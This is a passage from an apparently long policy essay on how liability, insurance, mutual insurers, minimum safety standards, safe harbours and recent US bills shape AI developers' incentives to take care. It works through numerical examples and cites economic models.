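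Whether this is an improvement depends on what the developer would have done without insurance. A developer too poor to have any reason to be careful would take no less care with insurance and would run fewer bad projects. A rich one would cut its spending on care from $20 million to nothing, which would raise the total cost of its flagship model from $60 million to $100 million a year.

Like Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout describes insurers supplying lawyers who stop outside investigators from telling a hacked company what they found, so the company never learns how to prevent the next attack. Both sides want laws that require more disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff think the United States could have required reports of cyberattacks twenty years earlier if officials had not assumed that insurers would collect the data. Trout would add strict liability for catastrophes, so that insurers would gain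 nothing by hiding evidence of carelessness.

### Nuclear reactors and car drivers

Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe without much data comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). A government report of the time estimated one in every 20,000. In a country with 95 reactors, that would be an incident about every four years by the insurers' estimate and about every 210 years by the government's. According to Trout, only the insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude.

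The insurers had good reason not to be complacent, because they would have lost money if their estimate of the risk had been too low. An estimate that was too high would have hurt them less, since it justified higher premiums. The estimate was also an average for all reactors. An insurer that knows the average risk can charge the industry the right total, but it encourages care only if it can tell safe reactors from dangerous ones.

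American nuclear insurers try to monitor plant operators by inspecting plants and adjusting premiums for the engineering of each one. Serious incidents have become more than ten times rarer, and Trout attributes much of this decline to the insurers. Their contribution is hard to isolate because government inspectors and the industry's own safety body were monitoring the same plants.

The evidence from car insurance is less favourable. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states between 1970 and 1998, when many of them made car insurance compulsory. They found that the laws led more drivers to buy insurance, which in turn led to more road deaths. Shavell's theory predicts this result when insurers can't observe how carefully their customers behave. Insurers at the time knew a driver's age and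 record, but couldn't observe habits such as following other cars too closely.

Newer technology lets insurers observe how careful their customers are. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a study of drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once the monitoring started. AI developers have no equivalent of a device that records every sharp turn, although logs of their agents' actions come close for some kinds of accident.

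The car results may understate the danger for AI. Drivers could die in a crash, so they have a strong reason to avoid one however good their insurance is, yet deaths still rose. An AI developer's staff are much less likely to be among the victims of its accidents.

### The insurance AI companies can buy in 2026

Most large insurers are trying to avoid AI risk altogether. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among those that asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Allen counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026. W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because the person suing it alleged that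 AI was used. In July, the parent company of the main publisher of standard policy wording confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

Many older policies don't mention AI, so the insurer may have to pay for accidents it never considered. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) cites an AIUC study which found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in such policies. An insurer that hasn't noticed a risk has no reason to price it or ask about precautions, so this cover creates moral hazard with nothing to offset it.

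A few specialists sell AI insurance, usually with coverage of no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. AIUC requires its customers to meet a safety standard it wrote for AI agents, and outside evaluators test them against it every three months. This is closer monitoring than most cyber insurers attempted. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million, and none of these specialists' policies is that large.

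Frontier developers need much more cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for new AI risks, and Allen notes that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Insurers are reluctant to offer more partly because they normally rely on customers having accidents at different times, and thousands of businesses use the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's policy, said insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

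Insurers also know little about what they would be covering. Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that insurers collected little data on how their customers used AI. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, judged in October 2025 that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable, including whether insurers know enough about the customer.

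Allen mainly worries that businesses will not adopt AI if they can't insure it. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is growing. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) suggests that insurers' retreat from AI could even make it safer, because AI companies would need clearer safety standards to win back insurers and nervous customers.

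The shortage of insurance need not make a rich developer less careful. A developer with $300 million of cover would still have to pay $700 million after a $1 billion accident, which is enough to make it spend $20 million on care even if its premium didn't depend on how careful it was. It would probably be less careful if insurers offered more cover and asked few questions. The shortage does more harm when the developer is poor, because its victims then have no insurer to pay them, and no insurer has a reason to check on the developer.

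### Making insurance compulsory

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* uses the example of cars to argue for compulsory liability insurance, which Weil also supports. American car insurers must pay for the injuries their customers cause, so they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. A safety certifier hired by an AI developer would not lose money if it was too lenient. In a paper funded by Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, Allen prefers licensed, independent certifiers. Allen responds to this concern by arguing that an insurer relying on a certifier's report would still have its own money at stake.

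Requiring insurance would affect rich and poor developers differently. The table shows yearly spending on care, in millions of dollars, by three developers like the one in the example, before and after a law requires them to buy full coverage.

| Developer's assets | No insurance | Full cover, insurer sees only verifiable care | Full cover, insurer sees all care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
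| 400 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 600 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

If insurers can see no more than a regulator can, a law requiring liability insurance makes the poorest developer more careful and the richest one less careful. If insurers can see nothing, all three developers spend nothing on care, and Shavell found that forbidding liability insurance can then be better than requiring it. In every case, the law has the further benefit that developers pay premiums for the whole expected harm and so drop projects that aren't worth it. A large deductible for developers that can afford one would keep most of this benefit without making the richest developer careless.

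The case for compulsory insurance is therefore strongest for small and medium-sized companies. For Alphabet or Microsoft, which could pay for most accidents themselves, the case depends on insurers correcting some other problem, such as managers who underestimate rare disasters.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends a narrow duty to insure, covering only catastrophes and only a few major developers. Customers and reputation already give companies a reason to avoid everyday errors. The paper also favours having a single specialised insurer cover all of these developers. Competition led cyber insurers to ask few questions, but with only one insurer, developers could not switch to another that asked fewer. A monopoly might overcharge, which is one reason to let the developers own it.

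The law would also have to ensure that somebody sells the insurance, because requiring cover that nobody offers amounts to a ban. Trout suggests that the government could force insurers to provide it through a shared company. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes private insurance for each developer, an industry fund for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for the largest ones. If the government didn't charge risky developers more for the federal reinsurance, they would again have no reason to make the largest losses less likely.

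Insurers would need to set a price before any catastrophe had happened. The federal government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Trout also favours such exercises, because insurers price a danger better once they have thought about it. Insurers could probably estimate how much a week without electricity would cost a city, but they would find it much harder to estimate how much another month of testing would reduce the chance of such a blackout. A premium has to reflect that reduction to reward the testing.

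### Developers that insure themselves

A developer might meet a duty to insure by setting up a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them.

The premium a developer pays its captive insurer stays within the same group of companies, and so does the loss from an accident. A rich developer would therefore have the same reason to be careful as if it were uninsured. For a poor developer, a captive with little money of its own would make no difference. If the law made the captive hold $600 million that the developer couldn't withdraw, that money would work much like a bond, and the group would spend $20 million on care.

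*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues against letting developers use captives of this kind to meet a duty to insure. A subsidiary lacks the authority to tell its parent to delay a release and has no reason to pay for research that would help the whole industry. But if outside insurers could see only verifiable care, making a rich developer switch from a captive to full outside cover would cut its spending on care from $20 million to $10 million. A captive can also buy reinsurance from an outside company, which would then have money at stake and a reason to ask questions.

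### A mutual insurer owned by rivals

A mutual insurer belongs to the companies it insures. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 22, 2026) proposes one for frontier AI developers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. Kvist and Dattani founded AIUC, and all three writers have a commercial interest in giving insurance a larger role.

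Suppose four developers like the one in the example form a mutual and share all their losses equally. If one of them spends the second $10 million on care, the group's expected losses fall by $20 million but its own share falls by only $5 million, so it has no reason to do this alone. If all four do it, each spends $10 million more and its expected losses fall by $20 million, so they would all gain from a rule requiring it. But each would gain more by secretly breaking the rule while the others followed it, because it would save $10 million on care and expect to pay only $5 million more for accidents.

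The rule works only if members can detect each other's carelessness. As under Friedman's proposal for shared liability, their engineers could judge each other's red teams better than most outsiders could. In a blog post on AI liability, Reddy describes a similar arrangement in nuclear power, where American reactor owners set up a body to monitor each other's safety partly because they share the cost of severe accidents.

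Reactor owners had less to hide from each other than AI developers do, because a power company in Ohio doesn't lose customers when one in Georgia sees its control room. But Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that many of the largest American law firms insure each other through mutuals despite competing for the same clients. An AI mutual could employ its own inspectors and forbid them to pass on what they learned, although the inspectors would probably come from the same few AI companies.

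A mutual would find research easier, because its members could benefit from it without monitoring their rivals. It could charge each of the four developers $3.75 million and fund the $15 million project that they each turned down. Trout expects members to care about each other's safety partly because a serious accident at one AI company could turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power.

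The members would also share some interests that the public does not. Like any liability insurer, a mutual could save money by making accidents harder to prove. It would have little reason to prevent losses above its maximum payout. Established developers might set standards that new competitors could not afford to meet. Trout notes that federal law protects insurers from much of antitrust law but would not allow a mutual to exclude AI companies arbitrarily.

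A mutual with only a few members would also be bad at spreading risk. If four members shared a $20 billion loss equally, each would owe $5 billion, which some might be unable to pay. Members would be hard to discipline too, because the mutual would lose a quarter of its premiums if one left.

The most careful developer may not want to join the mutual. Suppose one of the four spends $20 million on care and the others spend $10 million each. Its own expected losses are $40 million a year, but an equal share of the group's losses would be $55 million. It would gain from joining only if the others became more careful or paid higher premiums than it did. Trout would base premiums on each member's risk and activity, but the mutual would need to measure the difference in care. If developers don't form a mutual voluntarily, Trout suggests that the government could require them to carry catastrophe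 insurance. The careful developer would then have to compare the mutual with an outside insurer, which might know even less about its care.

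## Combining liability with minimum standards

A duty to insure works well only if insurers will offer coverage and can tell careful developers from careless ones. A regulator can instead require every developer, rich or poor, to take the precautions that an inspector can check, and rely on liability for the rest. Shavell's 1983 model, which supplied the formula for a firm's expected payment after an accident, also shows how combining standards with liability can work better than using either alone.

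### A floor for the developers that liability misses

A firm that faces both liability and a minimum standard takes the level of care the standard requires or the level that the threat of damages makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. Suppose the standard in the worked example requires the first $10 million of care, the part that an inspector can verify. The table shows three developers' yearly spending on care in millions of dollars.

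| Developer's assets | Strict liability only | Standard only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 600 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

The standard raises the poorest developer's spending on care from nothing to $10 million, which cuts the total cost of its model from $100 million a year to $70 million. The richest developer would have taken those precautions anyway, so the standard costs it nothing. That developer spends $20 million on care because it could still lose $600 million in an accident.

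A standard can also be too high. If an inspector could verify everything and the regulator required $40 million, the richest developer's total cost would rise from $60 million to $70 million. The result would be worse if only the first $10 million were verifiable and developers met the rest of the requirement with paperwork that prevented no harm. The poorest developer's model would then cost society $100 million a year, the same as with no rule. The richest would still add $10 million of hidden care, for a total of $90 million.

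In Shavell's numerical example, each firm could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the regulator can't tell which firms are more dangerous. Without liability, the best standard is $86.12 of care per firm. If firms also face a 90% chance of suit and have assets of $80,000, the best standard drops to $70. It then affects only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, since the threat of damages already leads the others to take more than $70 of care. With a 65% chance of suit and assets of $70,000, the best standard is $76. With a 50% chance and $60,000, liability is too weak to lead any firm to exceed the standard, which returns to $86.12.

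The model also covers regulators that know something about the danger that firms don't. If the harm is greater than firms expect, the best standard in the first case rises from $70 to $81. If it is smaller, firms already take too much care, and the best standard is zero. The possibility that firms underestimate the harm matters more for AI, because a standard also works on those developers, however rich they are.

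Standards do much less to correct activity levels. A developer with $200 million in assets would still run the second model, which earns $50 million a year, because care and expected damages would cost it only $22 million. Society would lose $20 million a year on that model instead of $50 million.

### When firms differ in what they own

All the firms in Shavell's model have the same assets. Schmitz (2000) showed in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that joint use is then better only because damages are too low. If courts set damages at the harm divided by the chance of suit, as Polinsky and Shavell propose, joint use is never better than the better of the two instruments alone. Liability already leads every firm that could pay in full to take the right care, so a standard could only make some of them spend too much on care. If the firms are so poor that a standard would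 work better than liability, the regulator can set it above the level of care liability would produce, and liability then has no effect.

Combining liability with a minimum standard can help when some firms are rich and others are poor, as in the AI example. Liability induces the rich firms to take care, and the standard makes the poor ones do so too. Schmitz finds that if enough firms are poor, the combination does better than either instrument alone, and the best standard is lower than it would be without liability.

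Schmitz adds that a regulator could do better by applying the standard only to poor firms, although this might be unacceptably unequal. In the AI example, exempting the rich developer would gain nothing, because it already takes the precautions that the standard requires. The exemption would help if some of the required spending were wasted. If $4 million of the required $10 million were useless to the rich developer, applying the standard to it would raise its total cost to $64 million.

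Schmitz also assumes that a regulator can verify all care. If that were true of AI developers, the regulator in the example could order each of them to spend $20 million and wouldn't need liability to improve care. Liability is useful in the example because the regulator can't verify the second $10 million.

### When nobody knows what a court will require

Standards can also help when unsettled negligence law leads firms to take too little care. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987; final journal version 1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that a firm takes too little care when it is very unsure how much a court will demand, because a little extra care then barely improves its chances of winning. A firm that is only slightly unsure takes too much care. Their example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology, and frontier AI is in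 a similar position now.

Suppose a court could see all of a developer's care. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the court will demand nothing, a 25% chance that it will demand $10 million of care, a 5% chance of $20 million and a 20% chance of $40 million. Care and damages together cost the developer an average of $25 million a year if it spends $10 million on care and $28 million if it spends $20 million, so it spends $10 million.

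Now a regulator requires $10 million. The developer was already spending that much, but it no longer expects any court to accept less, so it considers each of the remaining possible court standards twice as likely as before. Its average total cost is now $40 million if it spends $10 million on care and $36 million if it spends $20 million, so it spends $20 million. If the regulator had required the ideal $20 million, the developer would have put the chance of a court demanding $40 million at 80%, and would have spent $40 million. Kolstad and colleagues therefore conclude that the regulator should usually require less care than it wants.

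The result depends on how the developer interprets the standard. If it thinks the regulator's figure indicates what courts will accept, it will stay at $10 million. And if the threat of liability already leads developers to take too much care, any binding standard increases the excess. Schmitz's more basic objection is that regulation alone could always produce the right care in this model, so the model can't explain why a government would keep liability.

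Deaths are another reason to combine liability with standards, since no payment can fully compensate the victim. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that in such cases negligence alone can work badly if potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk, and that adding a standard may help.

### What compliance should count for in court

If a developer meets the standard and its model still causes harm, a court has to decide how much weight to give that compliance. American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. Shavell thinks this fits the theory, because the best standard is low when liability also applies, and a firm that has only met it may well have taken too little care.

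Under strict liability, compliance doesn't affect whether the developer pays. Under negligence, compliance helps the developer's defense, but a victim can still win by showing that the red team stopped early. In the earlier example, a one in six chance that discovery would reveal the missing care was enough to make a rich developer spend $20 million.

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it has met a stated standard. In the worked example, it would lead the developer with $600 million to cut its spending on care from $20 million to $10 million, because spending more would no longer save it anything. The total cost of its model would rise from $60 million to $70 million a year.

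A safe harbour also encourages activity, which may be good or bad. A developer that could pay in full would turn down the second model under strict liability. Under a safe harbour, the model would cost the developer only $10 million a year, so the developer would go ahead and society would lose $20 million a year.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, explain when encouraging activity is worth some loss of care. In their model, firms create benefits they can't charge for, as a drug company does when others build on its research. The government can't subsidise these firms, and courts sometimes hold a firm liable for leaving out precautions it didn't need, so some firms with safe products stay out of the market. A regulator that examines products beforehand can reassure these firms by limiting the damages they might owe.

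They find that a full safe harbour, which protects firms that meet the minimum standard from all liability, is best if the activity is worth having even when a careless firm does it. Otherwise, victims should still be able to sue firms that complied, but for lower damages. On this reasoning, full protection might suit vaccines but not aircraft.

To see how this could apply to AI, suppose the second model also brought $40 million a year of benefits to people who did not pay for it, such as researchers who learned from it. Society would gain $30 million a year if a developer ran the model with $20 million of care. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay damages in full would choose not to run it. Under a safe harbour, the developer would run it with $10 million of care, and society would gain $20 million.

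Lower damages would work better. If a developer that met the standard owed $550 million for a $1 billion accident, it would spend $20 million on care, expect to pay another $22 million in damages and make $8 million. Society would get the full $30 million. But a court or legislature would have to choose the discount well, because if damages were below $500 million, the developer would go back to spending $10 million on care.

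Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that courts can see perfectly whether a firm took precautions, so their model has no hidden care. They also give full protection only to firms whose products the regulator has judged not to need the precautions, and few people would put a frontier model in that group. Their argument therefore supports a discount more strongly than it supports immunity. Weil would keep damages equal to the harm and use grants, tax credits and prizes to reward the unpaid benefits. In the example, a $40 million subsidy would also achieve the full $30 million gain.

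In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked tort claims against its maker. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it refused to give drug makers similar protection. In both cases, a federal agency had examined the product before patients used it, which is a much more thorough review than checking that a company has published a safety document.

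### Safe harbours for developers that volunteer

A safe harbour can also give developers a reason to accept a standard that the government can't or won't impose. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed in 2025 that the government license private bodies to write standards for frontier AI and certify developers that choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. They would presumably remain liable for harm their own agents caused. If a private body became lax, the government could take away its licence.

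Ball's focus on misuse makes the proposal more attractive than a general safe harbour, because misuse is hard to trace and liability for it is already weak. Suppose a rich developer has a 20% chance of having to pay for a $1 billion accident caused by a criminal using its model. It spends nothing on care and expects to pay $20 million a year. If certification requires $10 million of care and ends this liability, the developer will join, and society's total cost will fall from $100 million to $70 million. But if the chance of paying were 60%, the developer would have spent $20 million on care without certification, and the safe harbour would reduce that to $10 million.

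Some poor developers might volunteer too. The one with $200 million in assets expects to pay $20 million a year in damages under strict liability, so it would spend $10 million to avoid them. A developer with less than $100 million would expect to pay less than $10 million in damages, so it wouldn't volunteer.

SB 813, a California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, used a similar idea. Under an early version, the attorney general would have approved private certifiers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against suits over injuries and property damage. This defence would have weakened the incentive that liability provides more than one limited to misuse claims. The bill stalled in the state Senate in 2025.

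These proposals work only if certification is rigorous. Certifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to require little, and a lenient certifier may lose only its licence, and only if the government notices.

### Standards that help liability work

A regulator can use standards to fix the weaknesses of liability rather than to demand care directly. An inspector can often check compliance with the necessary rules without judging how much care a developer took.

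Rules requiring better records and more assets can work better together than separately. The strictly liable developer with $600 million and an even chance of having to pay behaves as if it had $300 million, and it needs more than $500 million at stake to spend the full $20 million on care. Raising its chance of paying to 80% through better records would put only $480 million at stake, and raising its assets to $900 million would put only $450 million. Doing both would put $720 million at stake, so it would spend the full $20 million.

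Incident reports and logs both make it more likely that a developer will pay for harm, but reports help victims only if victims receive them. A police department or hospital can't learn anything from a report that stays in a government file.

Protecting whistleblowers helps mainly when nobody outside the company can see how much care it takes. An engineer who watched a manager cut testing short knows something an auditor might take months to find out. Under negligence, protecting that engineer raises the chance that a court will hear about the lack of care. Under strict liability, an employee can reveal that the company's model was behind an attack. A regulator can check that employment contracts don't forbid staff to speak up, but it will have more trouble spotting a company that quietly stops promoting employees who do.

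Requiring developers to prove they can pay damages, such as by posting a bond, raises the amount they stand to lose if they cause harm. It also discourages projects that aren't worth their risk, which a standard of care mostly doesn't do.

Penalties for breaking these rules have to rise with liability. If victims have only a 20% chance of tracing a $1 billion accident to the developer, a developer that could pay in full saves $800 million on average by not reporting it, and a fine of a few million dollars won't persuade it to report.

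### Which instrument should lead

Few people in this debate want to rely on only one instrument. In a 2024 article for Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung gave tort law an important but secondary role, mostly filling gaps until governments had proper AI regulation. Weil replied with *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, which puts liability first and uses other rules where it falls short.

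Some precautions are so clearly worthwhile that a regulator could safely require them. Weil accepts this but thinks developers are very likely to take the same precautions anyway if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. In the worked example, the developer with $600 million would take them, but the one with $200 million would not, and neither would one that badly underestimates the risk. So the value of a standard depends on how many developers are poor or overconfident, and requiring these precautions does little harm even if none are.

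Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that strict liability stops only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that regulation would slow innovation at least as much for the same gain in safety. Regulators know less than developers, so some of their rules will be too strict, like the $40 million standard, and others too lax. But the first $10 million of care prevents four times as much harm as it costs, so a regulator could be justified in requiring it even if its estimates were quite inaccurate.

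They also disagree about the nuclear system of capped liability and strict safety rules, which van der Merwe and colleagues suggested as a possible model. Weil considers it unsuitable because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, while nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so no regulator could write rules that guaranteed safety, short of a worldwide ban above some level of capability. This is a good argument against capping liability in exchange for compliance, but a weaker one for relying on liability, because a developer that doesn't know how to make its model safe can't do so under liability either. It can only do more research, wait or build something less capable. Strict liability encourages all of these, provided the developer can pay damages and believes in the danger.

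*The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, by Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), supports Weil's side with examples from a draft of the European Union's AI Act. The draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which they considered incompatible with how machine learning works. The EU later required data to meet those criteria only as far as possible. The draft also relied on human oversight, although people can review only a sample of an AI system's output and may miss rare but serious failures. Kretschmer and colleagues would make liability the main instrument and divide it between developers and the businesses that use their systems. Their criticism of the draft applies mostly to ambitious standards for how a system should work, and much less to a rule that a company must report a break-in.

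Weil names several problems that need something other than liability. A developer may be unable to protect its models from a foreign government's hackers, however much it would owe after a theft, so Weil thinks security rules and government help may be necessary. Courts in one country may not enforce judgments from another. Liability also doesn't reach some indirect harm. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them and start to catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and its next model causes an accident. No court could plausibly hold Meta liable for its contribution, so Weil thinks some direct regulation of open models may be justified.

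Whether liability or minimum standards should lead matters less than it first appears, because each is strongest where the other is weak. Weil is more persuasive about rich developers and traceable harm, especially when the best precautions are hidden or still undiscovered. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more persuasive about poor developers and catastrophes that give no warning. Both approaches depend on legislators, since Weil also wants statutes to establish strict liability and punitive damages.

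### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first considered a bill centered on liability, then enacted a law centered on disclosure. The bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The attorney general could have sued developers that didn't, with fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

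The liability in SB 1047 differed from that in the economic model because the state would have had to show that a developer had not met the law's requirements, and the fine depended on the cost of training rather than the harm. If the AI model in the worked example had cost $200 million to train, a first fine could have been at most $20 million. For a developer with a 6% yearly chance of an accident, that adds at most $1.2 million a year to the expected cost of skimping on care, while skimping saves it $10 million. The larger effect would probably have come from victims using the required safety plans as evidence in their own lawsuits.

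A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, who told NBC News that it was "more focused on transparency". The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Victims can still sue for their losses under ordinary tort law.

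A $1 million fine would be too small to enforce even the verifiable $10 million of care. If the developer with $200 million spent nothing on care, it would expect to pay $20 million a year in damages, or $21 million with the fine. If it complied, its expected total would be $22 million. Developers need less incentive to comply with SB 53, because writing a framework and filing a report cost little. But a developer chooses what to promise in its framework, so it can reduce the risk of a violation by promising little.

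Schwarcz and Wolff think California was right to move away from liability and towards collecting information. But the reports SB 53 requires could also make liability work better, by helping insurers and some victims. The law is therefore better seen as one half of a system that combines reporting with liability, and the liability half still depends on uncertain negligence law.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

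A federal law could replace much of what California has done. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). By October the company was showing lawmakers its own draft, which Politico published on October 16.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill is mostly an ex-ante standard. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models regularly (Ghaffary 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

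The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

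Under this condition the government could stop an obvious emergency but could do little about a developer that is merely careless. In the worked example, the developer that spends nothing on care has a 10% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. A court might well decide that the harm isn't imminent, and the amount falls just short of what the condition requires. An evaluator who thought the company's testing was half-hearted would also have to prove that a disaster was coming.

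The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of SB 53, but would leave child safety and civil rights laws alone. Stanciuc's account doesn't list tort law among the laws the draft would override, so victims could presumably still sue. But the state laws it would replace are the kind that help victims sue. If the federal versions made less information public, liability would become weaker even though its rules stayed the same.

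Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is today. Hashim also objected that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. (Trahan is also behind the CLAIM Act, so at least one member of Congress is pursuing both a federal standard and strict liability.)

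Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the company's earlier proposals for a small number of congressional offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and finds it inadequate, because people normally assume that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

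On December 7 Dario Amodei went further, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He admitted that the clause on state laws was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill. He now says federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic will support internal risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, waiting periods to slow AI systems' improvement of their successors, and powers to delay or block a dangerous model. It will also support evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.

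Those evaluators could observe a good deal of the care that is now hidden, but much of it would still be hard to prove in court. None of the measures on Amodei's list would change who pays when a model causes harm.
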